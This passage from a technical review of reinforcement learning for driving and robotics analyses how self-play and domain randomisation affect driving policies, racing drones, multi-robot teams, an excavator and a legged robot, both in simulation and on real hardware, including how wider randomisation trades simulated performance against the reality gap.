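Other failures seem to result from training among copies of the policy. In CARLA, the policy would pull out to pass a vehicle, meet another coming the other way, and stop. The oncoming car stopped too, and neither gave way. In Waymax, 11% of the failures that Sisask and colleagues examined began when the policy moved into another vehicle's lane and that vehicle hit it. A copy of the policy would probably have made room. They conclude that the policies relied too heavily on other vehicles to cooperate.

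Their tests of yielding give an example of such a habit. In 63 scenes, one car approached on a main road and another on a side road with a yield line. Both cars ran the Transformer policy, and they never collided. But in 59% of the scenes, the car on the main road let the other go first, contrary to the traffic rules. When the researchers hid the yield lines, the outcome changed in only one scene. The cars had some way of settling who went first, but it was not the one human drivers use. A human on the main road would expect the policy's car to wait, and testing the policy only with copies of itself would not reveal this misunderstanding.

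Sisask and colleagues also checked whether randomising the reward weights varied drivers' behaviour, and found that it partly did. Drivers with a collision weight below 0.1 were involved in 49% of collisions, compared with the 19% expected if the weights made no difference. But varying the off-road weight between 0.25 and 1, three quarters of its range, made no difference to how well drivers avoided the road's edge.

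It is hard to say how much of the gap to Gigaflow comes from each of these causes. The Tartu networks were about a tenth of the size of Gigaflow's and trained on 630 and 57 years of driving, compared with 9,500 for Gigaflow. They had also never trained on CARLA's maps, where they often stopped halfway through tight turns.

### Training disturbances in DriveZero

*DriveZero* (2026), a technical report from the car maker Xiaomi, describes a driving policy that normally trains alone among recorded and IDM traffic. The team also tried self-play, in which the policy controls up to ten other vehicles as well. They report that self-play scored highest with three disturbances switched off: history dropout, dynamics noise and front-vehicle braking, in which a few vehicles ahead brake suddenly, at up to 10 m/s², until they stop.

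That summary oversimplifies the results. The four self-play variants combine two on/off settings. One controls three perturbations (presumably those just named), and the other is labelled "augmentation". The table averages the scores for replayed and reactive traffic on three sets of nuPlan scenes.

| Training | Val14 (1,118 scenes) | Test14-hard (272) | Test14-random (261) | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
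| Self-play, neither | 94.5 | 89.5 | 95.3 | 93.11 |
| Self-play, augmentation | 94.6 | 88.2 | 93.8 | 92.24 |
| Self-play, perturbations | 94.4 | 88.2 | 94.2 | 92.29 |
| Self-play, both | 94.8 | 87.8 | 94.6 | 92.40 |
| No self-play | 94.7 | 89.6 | 94.8 | 93.01 |

A variant without the perturbations has the lowest mean. Adding them worsened the result by 0.82 points when augmentation was off but improved it by 0.16 when it was on, so the table shows no consistent penalty for training with perturbations.

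The differences are also small. On the hard set, one scene dropping from 95 points to zero lowers the score by 0.35, so about four such scenes would account for the gap of 1.3 between the first two rows. On Val14, by far the largest set, the variant with everything switched on did best. Each row reports the best checkpoint of a single run, so chance in training could explain the whole pattern.

Even if the loss were reliable, it would show only how the training disturbances affect driving in ordinary conditions. The benchmark contains none of those disturbances, so it can't measure how much training with them helps when a sensor fails or a car ahead stops suddenly. The team makes a similar point about self-play. They attribute its small benefit on nuPlan to the IDM traffic, which does not reward natural interaction, and they use the self-play version for real-world driving.

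Another of their experiments shows that better driving can score worse on a benchmark. A penalty for running red lights roughly halved violations, from 3.88% to 2.03%, but lowered the score in all six nuPlan tests, because nuPlan does not count red-light violations.

DriveZero's results also weaken the case that self-play explains Gigaflow's nuPlan score. Without self-play, the Xiaomi policy scored 94.25 on Val14 with reactive traffic, while Gigaflow scored 93.8. However, the Xiaomi policy had the advantage of training on scenes from nuPlan's own recordings.

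### Different physics for different road users

Gigaflow uses the same steering model for every road user, so its pedestrians move like very small cars. Two projects at Applied Intuition replaced this with separate physics for each class. In *TerraZero* (Wu, Rangesh and colleagues, 2026), pedestrians can turn on the spot, cyclists and cars follow a bicycle steering model, and lorries also have tyres that slip in corners. Like Gigaflow, *TerraZero* randomises each vehicle's reward weights and how it responds to controls, and gives drivers these values.

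Wu and colleagues also warn that a policy trained only against its own copies can settle into "perfectly symmetric equilibria", in which every copy relies on the others behaving the same way. They therefore add road users and obstacles that the policy does not control. These include IDM cars with cautious, normal or assertive styles, road users that follow a rule-based planner, parked cars, crashed vehicles, roadworks, and pedestrians who step out in the middle of the block. These additions vary behaviour directly, which changing a vehicle's brakes or tyres cannot do.

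The resulting policy scored 94.19 on Val14, slightly above Gigaflow, but differences between test set-ups can be much larger than that gap. CaRL, an earlier planner trained by reinforcement learning, scores 93.12 on the same benchmark in the DriveZero report and 90.60 in the TerraZero paper. The result on InterPlan, a set of 80 unusual scenes, is more convincing. The policy scored 70.87, compared with 63.66 for the best earlier planner. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the policy had practised with the kinds of hazard found in InterPlan, such as roadworks, accidents and jaywalkers, so the test is closer to in-range than the term "long tail" suggests. They did not train a version without the rule-based road users to measure how much those road users contributed. The policy also controls only vehicles, so neither score tests the separate physics for pedestrians and cyclists.

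Wu and colleagues also trained policies on five different collections of maps and tested each on the others. The choice of maps made almost no difference. A policy trained on five artificial towns came within 0.02 of the best on measures of realism and safety that run from 0 to 1. A policy trained only on US cities drove as realistically in Singapore, where traffic keeps left, as one whose training included Singapore. Wu and colleagues credit the randomisation, but they trained all five policies with it, so the experiment cannot show how the policies would have done without it.

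In *SHRED*, Chang, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of treating road users differently. They trained cars, pedestrians and cyclists together, each with its own physics, rewards and part of the network, and then trained a version in which all three shared everything. They compared the two versions on realism in the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, which measures how probable recorded human movements are under the simulated traffic. Recorded human driving scores 0.722 and a policy that never moves scores 0.501.

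The full version scored 0.631, the shared version 0.604 and Gigaflow 0.619. Separate treatment added 0.027, about an eighth of the gap between the scores for standing still and human driving. The clearest gain was in the likelihood of realistic speeds, which rose from 0.247 to 0.353, while the collision component stayed at 0.947. Because the full and shared versions differ in rewards and network as well as physics, physics alone may explain only a fraction of the gain. The rewards changed behaviour directly, for example by letting pedestrians wait at the kerb and by doubling a car's penalty for hitting a pedestrian. Chang and colleagues also report that training with all three kinds of road user produced a better driver than training with vehicles alone, especially in scenes with many interactions.

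Using human data is a more direct way to teach human habits. Drivers trained only to maximise reward may be unpredictable to people, so *SPACeR* (2025) adds a reward for acting like a model of human traffic. Wu and colleagues compared it with TerraZero on a later edition of the Waymo challenge. SPACeR's cars were about as realistic as TerraZero's (0.741 against 0.740), and its pedestrians and cyclists were more realistic (0.729 against 0.688). TerraZero's cars collided less often (0.6% against 3.6%).

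## Robots outside the simulator: what wider randomisation buys and costs

The driving scores above all come from simulators, where researchers choose both the training conditions and the test conditions. A physical robot has a weight, a motor response and sensor errors that nobody chose, and it meets effects that the simulator leaves out. Its score is therefore what it would get in simulation minus a loss, which roboticists call the reality gap:

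$$J_{\text{real}}(\pi)=J_{\text{sim}}(\pi)-\text{gap}(\pi).$$

Wider randomisation usually lowers $J_{\text{sim}}$, because one policy has to cover more conditions. It also tends to shrink the gap, because the real robot is more likely to resemble one of the simulated robots used in training. Widening the ranges improves performance on the real robot only while the gap shrinks by more than the simulated score falls. The cleanest measurement of both effects comes from drones flying alone.

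### One network for two racing drones

In *One Net to Rule Them All*, Ferede, Blaha and colleagues (2025) trained controllers for two racing quadcopters, one with 3-inch propellers and one with 5-inch. Compared with the larger drone, the smaller one has about half the thrust for its weight, motors that spin about 50% faster, and less than half the ability to pitch. Each drone had 12 seconds to fly as far as it could round a figure-eight course with seven gates, each 1.5 m wide. Each controller is a small network without memory that turns the drone's current position, motion and motor speeds directly into commands for the four motors.

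They fitted a simulated model to flight data from each drone and trained four specialist networks on each model. One used the fitted values exactly, and the others varied every value by up to 10%, 20% or 30% either way. All four count as specialists here because each serves a single drone, though only the first is one in the strict sense. They also trained one generalist on ranges wide enough to include both drones. The thrust coefficient, for example, ranged from 10 to 30, and the fitted values were 14 and 27. All nine networks trained for 100 million steps.

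The table gives averages over 1,000 simulated flights. One point of reward is roughly one metre of progress towards the next gate.

| Policy | 3-inch reward | 3-inch crashes | 5-inch reward | 5-inch crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist, no randomisation | 78.6 | 0.6% | 99.4 | 2.0% |
| Specialist, 10% | 77.6 | 0.3% | 92.8 | 1.5% |
| Specialist, 20% | 69.0 | 0.0% | 88.3 | 0.3% |
| Specialist, 30% | 60.0 | 0.0% | 74.0 | 0.1% |
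| Generalist | 64.7 | 5.4% | 76.8 | 1.2% |

In simulation, the generalist scored 18% lower than the unrandomised specialist on the 3-inch drone and 23% lower on the 5-inch drone, but it could fly both. The unrandomised specialists crashed in every run on the other drone, and the specialists trained with 30% randomisation crashed in at least 99.8% of runs because their training ranges did not cover the other drone. For thrust, the range around the 3-inch drone ends at 18.6 and the range around the 5-inch drone begins at 19.0.

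### The same policies in real flight

Ferede and colleagues then flew each specialist on its own drone and the generalist on both. Each policy made three flights on one battery charge, and the researchers repeated every flight in simulation from the same starting point. The table shows averages over the three flights, with gaps calculated from the unrounded rewards.

| Policy | 3-inch, simulated | 3-inch, real | Gap | 5-inch, simulated | 5-inch, real | Gap |
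|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist, no randomisation | 80.9 | 8.1 | 72.8 | 99.3 | 13.0 | 86.3 |
| Specialist, 10% | 78.0 | 59.7 | 18.3 | 95.4 | 72.2 | 23.3 |
| Specialist, 20% | 69.7 | 55.6 | 14.1 | 89.6 | 71.3 | 18.3 |
| Specialist, 30% | 60.6 | 53.6 | 7.0 | 74.1 | 62.9 | 11.2 |
| Generalist | 69.8 | 49.3 | 20.5 | 77.5 | 61.1 | 16.3 |

A little randomisation made a large difference to the 3-inch drone. Going from none to 10% lowered the simulated reward by 3 points but cut the gap between simulated and real reward by 55. Without randomisation, the drone got through only five to seven gates before it missed one. Going from 10% to 20% lowered the simulated reward by another 8 points and cut the gap by only 4, so the real reward fell. The 30% specialists had the smallest gaps but the lowest real rewards of the randomised specialists, so a small gap alone is a poor sign of a good policy.

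In real flights, the generalist's reward was 17% below that of the best specialist on the 3-inch drone and 15% below on the 5-inch one. The gap is different when measured in gates passed, which matter more in a race. On the 3-inch drone, the generalist passed 31 gates per flight and the 10% specialist passed 38 or 39. On the 5-inch drone, the generalist passed 46 and the 10% specialist passed 46 or 47. The 20% specialist passed 48 or 49 on the 5-inch drone, despite a slightly lower reward than the 10% one. Ferede and colleagues conclude that their reward does not quite match fast racing.

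The specialists were also slower than the theoretical optimum. For the 5-inch model, the best possible lap takes 1.07 seconds, while the fastest learned policy took 1.6 seconds in simulation and 1.9 in reality. The generalist would be further behind a better specialist.

### Two surprises

The generalist trained on far wider ranges than the 30% specialists, yet it earned more reward in simulation on both drones. Ferede and colleagues do not explain this, but the reason may lie in how they randomised the motors. For the specialists, each motor's parameters varied independently. At 30%, one motor could roll the drone nearly twice as strongly as another, so the policy had to cope with lopsided drones. For the generalist, a value common to all four motors varied widely, and each motor differed from it only slightly. A weak but balanced drone may well be easier to fly fast than a lopsided one.

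In real flight the order reversed, and the 30% specialists scored higher than the generalist on both drones. On the real 3-inch drone, one motor's roll coefficient was 479, while the other three were between 598 and 650. That spread was slightly wider than the generalist's training allowed, even though each value on its own was within range. This could also be why the generalist crashed more often on that drone in simulation. The smaller differences may be due to chance, since the results cover one network per setting.

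It is also surprising that giving the generalist more information did not clearly improve its reward. Ferede and colleagues tried adding the last one to three actions or states to its inputs, reaching up to 0.3 seconds back, and also tried adding the drone's true physical parameters. A network that knew those parameters could in principle have matched the specialist, gaining 14 points on the small drone and 23 on the large one in simulation, so the failure must lie in the training or the network. Ferede and colleagues suggest longer training, different settings or another way of representing the parameters. Peng and colleagues' robot arm did benefit from memory, so this result does not show that inference is useless on real machines.

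The best results came from measuring each drone, then randomising by 10 or 20% around the measurements. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* also recommends measuring before randomising for tasks that need precision. The review *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (2026) describes a four-legged robot from 2018 for which randomised physics was not enough, and its developers also had to improve their model of the motors. The developers of *ZEST* (2026), a system for athletic robot movements, varied the masses of the robot's parts only slightly, because too much variation made policies overly conservative or aggressive.

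### Teams have more ways to fail

A single drone that flies a little off course may miss a gate. When a car in a team drifts, its neighbours also have to react, and their steering is imperfect too. Another difficulty is that physical robots act at slightly different times, whereas simulators often move all the agents in step.

Beerwerth, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot MARL Benchmark in the Cyber-Physical Mobility Lab*, measured how much a team can lose this way. They trained four simulated cars to share an intersection, in a simulator without noise or delay, and they describe no randomisation of the cars' physics. They then tested teams of three on a larger map in the original simulator, in a more realistic simulator fitted to recordings of the real cars, and with physical cars at 1:18 scale. The cars collided 0.37 times per 100 m in the original simulator, 2.10 times in the more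 realistic one and 4.49 times in the physical tests. Over 18-second runs, that is about one collision every seven runs in the original simulator and nearly two per run with the real cars.

The first increase has several possible causes, because the second and third settings also used an extra controller to follow the planned path. Since both of those settings used the same controller, the second increase is a better measure of the reality gap, but it is uncertain because the 27 runs in each setting varied a great deal. If you average only the middle half of the runs, the rate rises from 1.5 to 2.5.

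Beerwerth and colleagues credit the policies with "strong resilience" because the cars recovered from collisions and disturbances. In the physical runs, however, the researchers put the cars back on the road by hand after each collision, so the policies were only partly responsible for those recoveries. The researchers limited the physical experiment to three cars because five collided too often in preliminary trials.

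### Three real cars on one track

The best evidence that randomisation helps a physical team comes from *Transferring Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies for Autonomous Driving using Sim-to-Real* (Candela, Parada and colleagues, 2022), which used Duckietown, a miniature town for small two-wheeled robots. Three robots drove round a track as fast as they could, past three parked ones. Each moving robot observed the distance and speed of the nearest robots and chose whether to accelerate, brake, change lane or carry on. A separate routine did the steering.

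Candela and colleagues trained three policies, with no, medium and high randomisation. Medium randomisation varied the steering and the motor gain by 20% either way, and high randomisation varied them by 50%. Both levels also varied the motors' strength, a tendency to pull to one side and random steering errors. The researchers ran each policy 30 times in simulation and 30 times on the real robots.

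The policy trained without randomisation scored highest in simulation but lowest of the three on the real track, where the policy trained with medium randomisation did best. The highly randomised policy collided least often and left the track least often, but it came second because it drove more slowly. A moderate range also gave the best real result in the drone flights.

Candela and colleagues report that the randomised policies earned 1.85 times as much reward on average as a hand-written driving rule. This headline figure is harder to interpret because it combines the benefit of learning with the benefit of randomisation. The relevant comparison is with the unrandomised policy, but they show it only in a bar chart. They also trained only one policy at each level of randomisation, so averaging over the 30 runs reduces the effect of chance in driving but not in training.

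Randomising the cars in a team can prepare a driver both for its own imperfect steering and for neighbours that wander. Candela and colleagues found that the randomised policies changed lanes much more often in reality than in simulation, perhaps to avoid robots that were about to hit them. If so, the policies may have benefited from training among varied neighbours, since the real robots all behaved slightly differently. An experiment could separate the two effects by randomising only the driver's own car in one version and only its neighbours in another.

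### One real car and its virtual teammates

Samak, Samak and Krovi (2024), in *Mixed-Reality Digital Twins*, also compared three levels of randomisation in two tasks. In one, four small cars crossed an intersection while sharing their positions, headings and speeds. In the other, two cars raced each other using laser distance sensors, without exchanging information. The high level doubled every range used at the low level.

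| Parameter | Task | Low | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in position | Intersection | 1 cm | 2 cm |
| Error in heading | Intersection | 1° | 2° |
| Error in speed | Both | 1 cm/s | 2 cm/s |
| Error in laser distances | Racing | 1 mm | 2 mm |
| Error in throttle and steering commands | Both | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Surface friction | Intersection | ±0.1 | ±0.2 |
| Communication delay | Intersection | 0–10 ms | 0–20 ms |
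| Centre of mass | Racing | ±5 cm | ±10 cm |
| Suspension stiffness | Racing | ±100 N/m | ±200 N/m |
| Tyre stiffness | Racing | ±2.5 N/rad | ±5 N/rad |

The errors are standard deviations, assuming the published noise values are variances. The simulator drew new errors at every step. The cars trained in 25 copies of the intersection at once, and the other parameters varied between copies.

This is the only one of these physical experiments to vary communication between teammates, but the variation was tiny. A car travelling at 1 m/s moves 1 cm in 10 ms, so the longest delay at the low level made a teammate's reported position wrong by about as much as the ordinary position error did. No messages were lost or affected by distance.

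Samak and colleagues ran each policy 16 times in simulation and 16 times with a physical car. In their results below, the success and win rates combine the simulated and physical runs.

| Result | No randomisation | Low | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intersection, success rate | Average above 45% | As high as 80% | At most 40% |
| Intersection, gap between simulation and reality | 9.4% | 4.1% | 33.9% |
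| Racing, win rate of each car | 30–45% | 35–47% | Below 25% |
| Racing, gap between simulation and reality | 6.9% | 2.9% | 9.0% |

Low randomisation did best in both tasks, and high randomisation did worse than no randomisation. The advantage of low randomisation over none is less certain than it looks in the table. At the intersection, one published figure is an average and the other is a maximum. In racing, the win rates differ by less than one race in 16.

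With longer training, the highly randomised policy might have come closer to the others, or it might still have done poorly. Every policy trained for 1 million steps, a hundredth of what Ferede and colleagues used, and training fluctuated more as randomisation increased. In Duckietown, by contrast, high randomisation did better than no randomisation on the real robots. The labels "low" and "high" mean different things in the two projects, so the results do not contradict each other.

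In the physical tests, one real car drove in an open space while its teammates or its opponent existed only in the simulator. A computer combined their positions with the real car's measured position, and all collisions were virtual. Each agent took a turn as the physical car. This is a cheap and safe way to test whether a policy works with real motors, tyres and sensors, but it cannot show what happens when several imperfect cars react to each other. Those interactions often went wrong in Beerwerth and colleagues' physical runs.

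In a further test outside the training conditions, on a turf mat, the policy with low randomisation succeeded at the intersection less than half the time. After extra training on the mat with the real car in the loop, its success rate rose to about 75%. Randomisation had probably not covered a surface like this, and some real experience was an effective substitute for that coverage.

### Racing drones that randomise narrowly

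Other physical systems trained with randomisation work well, so policies trained this way can transfer. But these systems have no unrandomised version to compare with, so we can't tell whether the randomisation was necessary.

Training for the drone racers in *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* varied mass by 5% and delayed commands by up to 40 ms, in addition to the 10% variation in thrust, drag and inertia mentioned earlier. These ranges are narrow because the researchers had an accurate model and nearly identical drones, which weigh 220 g, give or take 3 g. The delay is the largest disturbance, since a drone at the top speed of 22 m/s travels almost 90 cm in 40 ms.

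The opponents varied far more than the physics did. In three quarters of the training races, the learning drone met earlier versions of itself, and in the rest it met opponents from a fixed set of 20 policies. Four of these had trained alone and flew as fast as possible without reacting to other drones. The other 16 were saved at different stages of training from four drones that had trained together.

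The policy then raced on real drones against Marvin Schaepper, a five-time Swiss champion. The table shows the average share of the three-lap race each pilot completed before crashing.

| Race | Learned policy | Schaepper |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 100% | 100% |
| One drone against Schaepper, five races | 100% | 53% |
| Three drones against Schaepper, four races | 92% | 58% |
| Four drones without a human | 91% | – |

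In all but one of the races, every learned drone finished ahead of Schaepper. In the other, two of the drones collided and he came second. He was usually behind and crashed while taking risks to catch up, so the completion rates partly reflect who was ahead. They are still strong evidence that the policy can fly safely near a person it never trained with.

Simulated races show that the variety of opponents mattered. The researchers ran 64,000 races between four drones with different kinds of training. Policies trained alone had the fastest average lap, at 4.93 seconds, but crashed in most races. The policy trained against varied opponents averaged 4.96 seconds and completed more of its races than any other kind. In another test, copies of one policy raced each other in groups of up to eight. Policies trained alone crashed 78% of the time on average, compared with 23% for the policy trained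 against varied opponents. With eight drones, twice as many as in training, it completed 56% of the race.

The four drones that had trained together, each with its own policy, avoided each other almost perfectly because each had settled on a different line through the course. When the researchers raced copies of one drone's policy against each other, all the copies took the same line and completed only about 60% of the race. This is the opposite of the problem in Overcooked, where copies of a policy worked well together but did poorly with unfamiliar partners.

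Simulating teammates' effects on each other more accurately also helped. A drone pushes air downwards and disturbs any drone below it, so the researchers added this airflow to their simulator. To test it, they flew one drone in a circle half a metre above another. The lower drone held its height better if its training had included the airflow. Varying a single drone's mass or drag would not have taught it where the disturbed air was.

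In a smaller project, *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing*, Pasumarti, Bianchi and Loquercio (2025) trained some drones alone, with a reward for progress along the course, and others against an opponent, with rewards mainly for reaching gates and finishing laps first. The drones trained against an opponent transferred more reliably to the real world. Both groups used the same simulator, randomisation and hardware, so randomisation cannot explain the difference. The two kinds of training differed in both rewards and the presence of an opponent, so the comparison does not show which of those mattered.

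### Four-legged robots pulling a load

In *Decentralized Navigation of a Cable-Towed Load using Quadrupedal Robot Team via MARL*, Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) trained teams of one to four robots to pull a box on cables past obstacles. A central planner works out a route for the box, and each robot uses what it observes nearby to decide how to move. Training varied the box's weight, cable length, friction and the robots' response to commands from episode to episode, and added noise to the observed positions. The policy did not receive the true values, but it had a recurrent memory that it could use to infer them.

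Simulating every leg would have been too slow, so Chen and colleagues represented each robot as a sliding box and randomised how strongly it followed its commands. They credit this randomisation with closing the gap between the box and a walking robot, and with allowing a team to mix two robot models, the Unitree A1 and Go1.

The policy worked on real robots without further training. Teams of one to four pulled the box round a corner, and the team of four consisted of one A1 and three Go1s. Four robots also took the box through a gap 2.3 m wide. Two robots pulled and two followed behind when the load was 1 kg, while three pulled and one followed when it was 4.6 kg. When the researchers added weight partway through, a third robot began pulling.

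Chen and colleagues call this promising but not surprising, because the weight had varied in training. That is fair, but they did not train a team with a fixed weight for comparison. They also did not state the training ranges, so it is unclear whether 4.6 kg fell within them. The runs on real robots were demonstrations, with no success rates reported. In simulation on new maps, the success rate was 81% with one robot and about 70% with two to four.

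Two other demonstrations come closer to testing resilience. In one, somebody pushed a robot 36 cm out of place during the task, and it returned to its course without hitting the others. Training had not included pushes like this. In the other, the researchers removed one of the four robots, and the remaining three all moved to the front and kept pulling. Training had included teams of three, but the policy was not given the number of robots and had to detect the change from its own observations.

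The policy trained with one robot first, then two, three and four, rather than with randomly varied team sizes, because each size needed its own value network during training. This order caused forgetting. After training in a team of four, the policy did about 20% worse with a single robot than it had at the start. Chen and colleagues largely prevented this by penalising the policy for moving too far from its earlier versions. Drawing a new team size for each episode would be another way to keep old skills in practice, but they considered training on all sizes at once impractical.

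### Sight and communication on real robots

The physical experiments mostly randomise motors, mass, friction, delays and measurement errors, because roboticists cannot measure these perfectly. They usually know how far a sensor or radio reaches, so they have less reason to randomise it. But that range can still change in use, for example in fog or behind a wall.

Most of these robots also have unusually good information about their teammates. Cameras around the room track the Duckietown cars, the racing drones and the towing robots, and a computer passes on the positions. Each towing robot sees only a square map 3.42 m wide, centred on itself, and the map's size never changes. Training for the multi-drone races sometimes hid opponents at random, but this is a poor substitute for a shorter sight range, just as random message loss is a poor substitute for a shorter communication range. The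 researchers did not report what this hiding contributed.

Testing sight range on physical robots would need little new equipment. Software already sends each robot the others' positions, so it could withhold the positions and messages of teammates beyond a chosen distance. Researchers could then repeat the comparison proposed for TigerClaw with real motors and collisions.

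## Which parameters to randomise, and how widely

In most of these physical trials, the researchers chose the training ranges by judgement. Anyone randomising sight range, communication range and capabilities would first have to decide whether all three need to vary. If a team that copes with one disturbance usually copes with others, randomising whichever parameter is easiest to change would be enough.

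Li and colleagues ran the largest test of that idea, with 82,620 experiments. They covered 18 tasks in four simulated environments: robot hands handling objects, a swarm of quadrotors, traffic control, and voltage control in a power grid. They used three learning algorithms and started from one set of default training settings. They then changed 15 settings, such as the learning rate or the size of the network, one at a time, which gave 34 configurations. They trained each configuration five times on each task and tested each trained team 27 times: once without disturbance, 13 times with a disturbance running, and 13 times starting from the state a disturbance had left behind.

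$$5\times 18\times 34\times 27=82{,}620.$$

So the headline number counts tests, and by this formula there were 3,060 trained teams. The 13 disturbances were of three kinds:

- **Observations (six).** Random noise, an attack that picks the most damaging error at each step, or a trained attacker distorts what the agents observe. Each of these affects either all agents or, at twice the strength, a single agent.
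- **Actions (six).** A random, greedy or trained bad policy partly replaces the agents' own, again for all agents or more strongly for one.
- **Environment (one).** The test draws 50 sets of physical parameters, such as mass, and counts only the worst result.

### Robustness to one disturbance may not carry over

Scores under two disturbances of the same kind tended to rise and fall together. The correlation was weaker between different kinds, so a team that handled faulty actions well might do badly with faulty observations. It was also weaker between disturbances that affected one agent and those that affected the whole team.

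The statistical tests by Li and colleagues show only that some correlations are weaker than others, so their term "uncorrelated" is too strong for these disturbances. The published degrees of freedom also suggest that the tests counted each pair of disturbances twice. Counting each pair once would roughly halve the test statistics. The difference between kinds of disturbance would still be significant, but the difference between disturbing one agent and disturbing the whole team might not be. The second comparison also mixes the number of agents affected with the strength of the disturbance.

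The teams in these comparisons had trained without disturbances, so any robustness they had was accidental. Robustness from deliberate training could in principle carry over better to other kinds of disturbance, though Li and colleagues cite two earlier methods where it did not. Teams trained with EIR-MAPPO to withstand faulty actions remained vulnerable to faulty observations, and teams trained with M3DDPG to withstand small disturbances of every agent failed under a large disturbance of a single agent.

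One of their results also suggests that training protects a team specifically against the kinds of disturbances it included. MADDPG, the algorithm that adds noise to its actions throughout training, was the most robust to faulty actions, while the other two algorithms coped better with faulty observations. If sight and communication follow the same pattern, a team trained with varied sight ranges would get little protection against lost messages, so training would need to vary communication too.

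### Tuning can look like robustness

Li and colleagues also picked the best training settings for each task. Compared with the defaults, this raised average performance without disturbances by 52.60%, robustness by 34.78% and resilience by 60.34%. The same settings raised robustness by 65.83% in ERNIE, a method designed for robustness.

These gains are probably somewhat inflated, because the researchers chose the settings that maximised the same scores they then reported. Early stopping, one of the recommended settings, saves the version of a team that does best on performance, robustness and resilience combined, so it uses the disturbance tests to choose the team. Even so, the gains are as large as many that other papers attribute to a new method. Some of the settings are also standard in the experiments described earlier, such as letting all agents share one network, which often lowered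 robustness and resilience, especially when agents needed different strategies.

A trial of randomisation therefore needs a well-tuned specialist. If researchers tune the generalist but leave the specialist at its defaults, they could find a gain of a third that is due entirely to tuning. Both policies should get the same number of tuning attempts, with one set of disturbances for choosing the settings and another for the final test. Li and colleagues did not train any team with randomised scenario parameters, so we don't know whether randomisation would add to the gains from tuning or mostly overlap with them.

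### Removing one group of parameters at a time

Researchers can find out which parameters matter by randomising all of them, then leaving out one group at a time. *Autonomous Obstacle Removal for Excavators through Policy Learning with Particle Simulation* (Kadokawa, Alcantara Tacora et al., 2026) does this for a single machine, a 12-ton excavator that digs obstacles out of the ground. Before each scoop, the policy receives a depth map and a map of the visible obstacle, then chooses where to dig, how deep, and how far to drag the bucket.

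The simulator varied the soil, the obstacles and the camera. The soil parameters included the friction and mass of the particles and the heaps of soil on the ground. The obstacle parameters were weight, friction and shape, and the camera parameters were position, angle and depth errors. The success rates below are averages over seven obstacle shapes and five training runs.

| Groups randomised in training | Success rate |
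|---|---|
| Soil, obstacle and camera | 91.2% |
| Soil and obstacle | 76.5% |
| Soil and camera | 69.2% |
| Obstacle and camera | 61.4% |
| None of the three | 32.5% |

Removing the soil group caused the largest loss, 29.8 percentage points. The losses from removing each group separately add up to 66.5 points, more than the 58.7 points lost when all three were removed together. The separate losses therefore overlap, so we cannot treat each one as that group's own share of the benefit.

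The test also favoured full randomisation, because it took place in a simulator where all three groups varied. A policy trained without soil randomisation therefore faced conditions outside its training range. On the real excavator, the fully randomised policy succeeded more than 90% of the time, while the policy trained with none of the three groups randomised succeeded less than 20% of the time. Kadokawa and colleagues did not try the intermediate versions on the real excavator or test whether full randomisation reduced performance under fixed conditions.

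The groups also mix uncertain physics with variety in the task. Without soil randomisation, the listed settings included no heaps of soil over the obstacle, and without obstacle randomisation, the obstacle was always a single box. Part of the loss in performance therefore came from a lack of practice on buried or awkwardly shaped objects. The same problem could arise when randomising a team's capabilities, because changing the line-up can alter both the agents' abilities and the strategy needed to win.

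A similar experiment on teams would be manageable, since sight range, communication range and capabilities can each be fixed or randomised, giving only eight combinations. Training all eight would show how the parameters interact, which fixing them one at a time cannot show.

### Uniform sampling

The simplest way to draw values for the chosen parameters is uniform sampling, the usual form of domain randomisation. The simulator draws each parameter independently between fixed limits, which requires no data from the real system and no estimate of difficulty. However, as the number of parameters grows, hard values of all of them rarely occur together. Suppose the task is hardest when sight range, communication range and speed are each in the lowest tenth of their limits. All three will be that low in about one episode out of 1,000. If an episode lasts 100 steps, a training run of 20 million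 steps contains 200,000 episodes, of which only about 200 have this combination.

*Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell, 2025) tightens an upper bound by Chen and colleagues on how much reward the ideal policy for uniform randomisation can lose on the real system, compared with the best policy for that system. For $M$ clearly distinguishable simulators and episodes of $H$ steps, the bound grows in proportion to $M^3\log(MH)$, so doubling the number of simulators multiplies it by a little over eight. The actual loss may be far smaller.

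Uniform sampling also keeps drawing settings where success is impossible, such as some kitchens in Overcooked and perhaps a sight range of 3 in 3S-vs-5Z.

### Widening the range as the policy succeeds

Adaptive methods start with a narrow range and widen it when the policy is ready. Bai, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *HORIZON*, developed a careful version for a single four-legged robot. They sorted its parameters into seven groups: motors, mass, pushes from outside, ground contact, inertia, centre of mass and starting position. Each group has a narrow starting range and a wide outer limit. The robot's mass, for example, starts at 0.9 to 1.1 times normal and can go as far as 0.4 to 5 times. Training repeats these steps:

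1. Choose one group and propose a wider range for it, while the other groups keep the ranges the policy has already mastered.
2. Train the policy on the proposed range for a while.
3. Check that the robot stays up for at least 85% of a full episode and follows its commands closely enough.
4. Test the policy again under the conditions of the last saved version. Its tracking error may be at most 5% higher than before, and its reward at most 5% lower.
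5. If it passes both tests, save the policy and accept the new range. Otherwise, restore the last saved version and try a smaller step or a different group.

The smaller step goes 40% of the way from the mastered limit $f^*$ to the failed one $f^-$:

$$f_{\text{next}}=f^*+0.4\,(f^--f^*).$$

If the robot has mastered twice its normal mass but failed at three times, the next attempt is at 2.4 times. Restoring the saved policy matters because a policy learns from its own behaviour. A robot that falls over immediately collects little useful experience, and training on that experience can damage skills the policy already had. When Bai and colleagues trained on the hard ranges from the start, or removed the restoring step, the robot could not stay upright reliably.

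Failure at a wider range was often temporary. The first attempt to widen the motor range failed after about 4,500 training iterations, but the policy later mastered a much wider one. The test for lost skills also helped predict further progress. Progress followed 85.8% of phases that passed every test, but only 55.6% of phases in which the robot stayed up and followed its commands yet had lost earlier skills.

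### Results beyond normal conditions

Bai and colleagues tested the policies under conditions more extreme than a robot would normally meet. The table gives success rates in per cent, averaged over five training runs.

| Training | Motors changed | Ground contact changed | Centre of mass changed | All seven groups changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HORIZON, four groups widened | 69.3 | 94.5 | 71.1 | 36.8 |
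| HORIZON, all seven widened | 63.4 | 98.5 | 69.0 | 28.1 |
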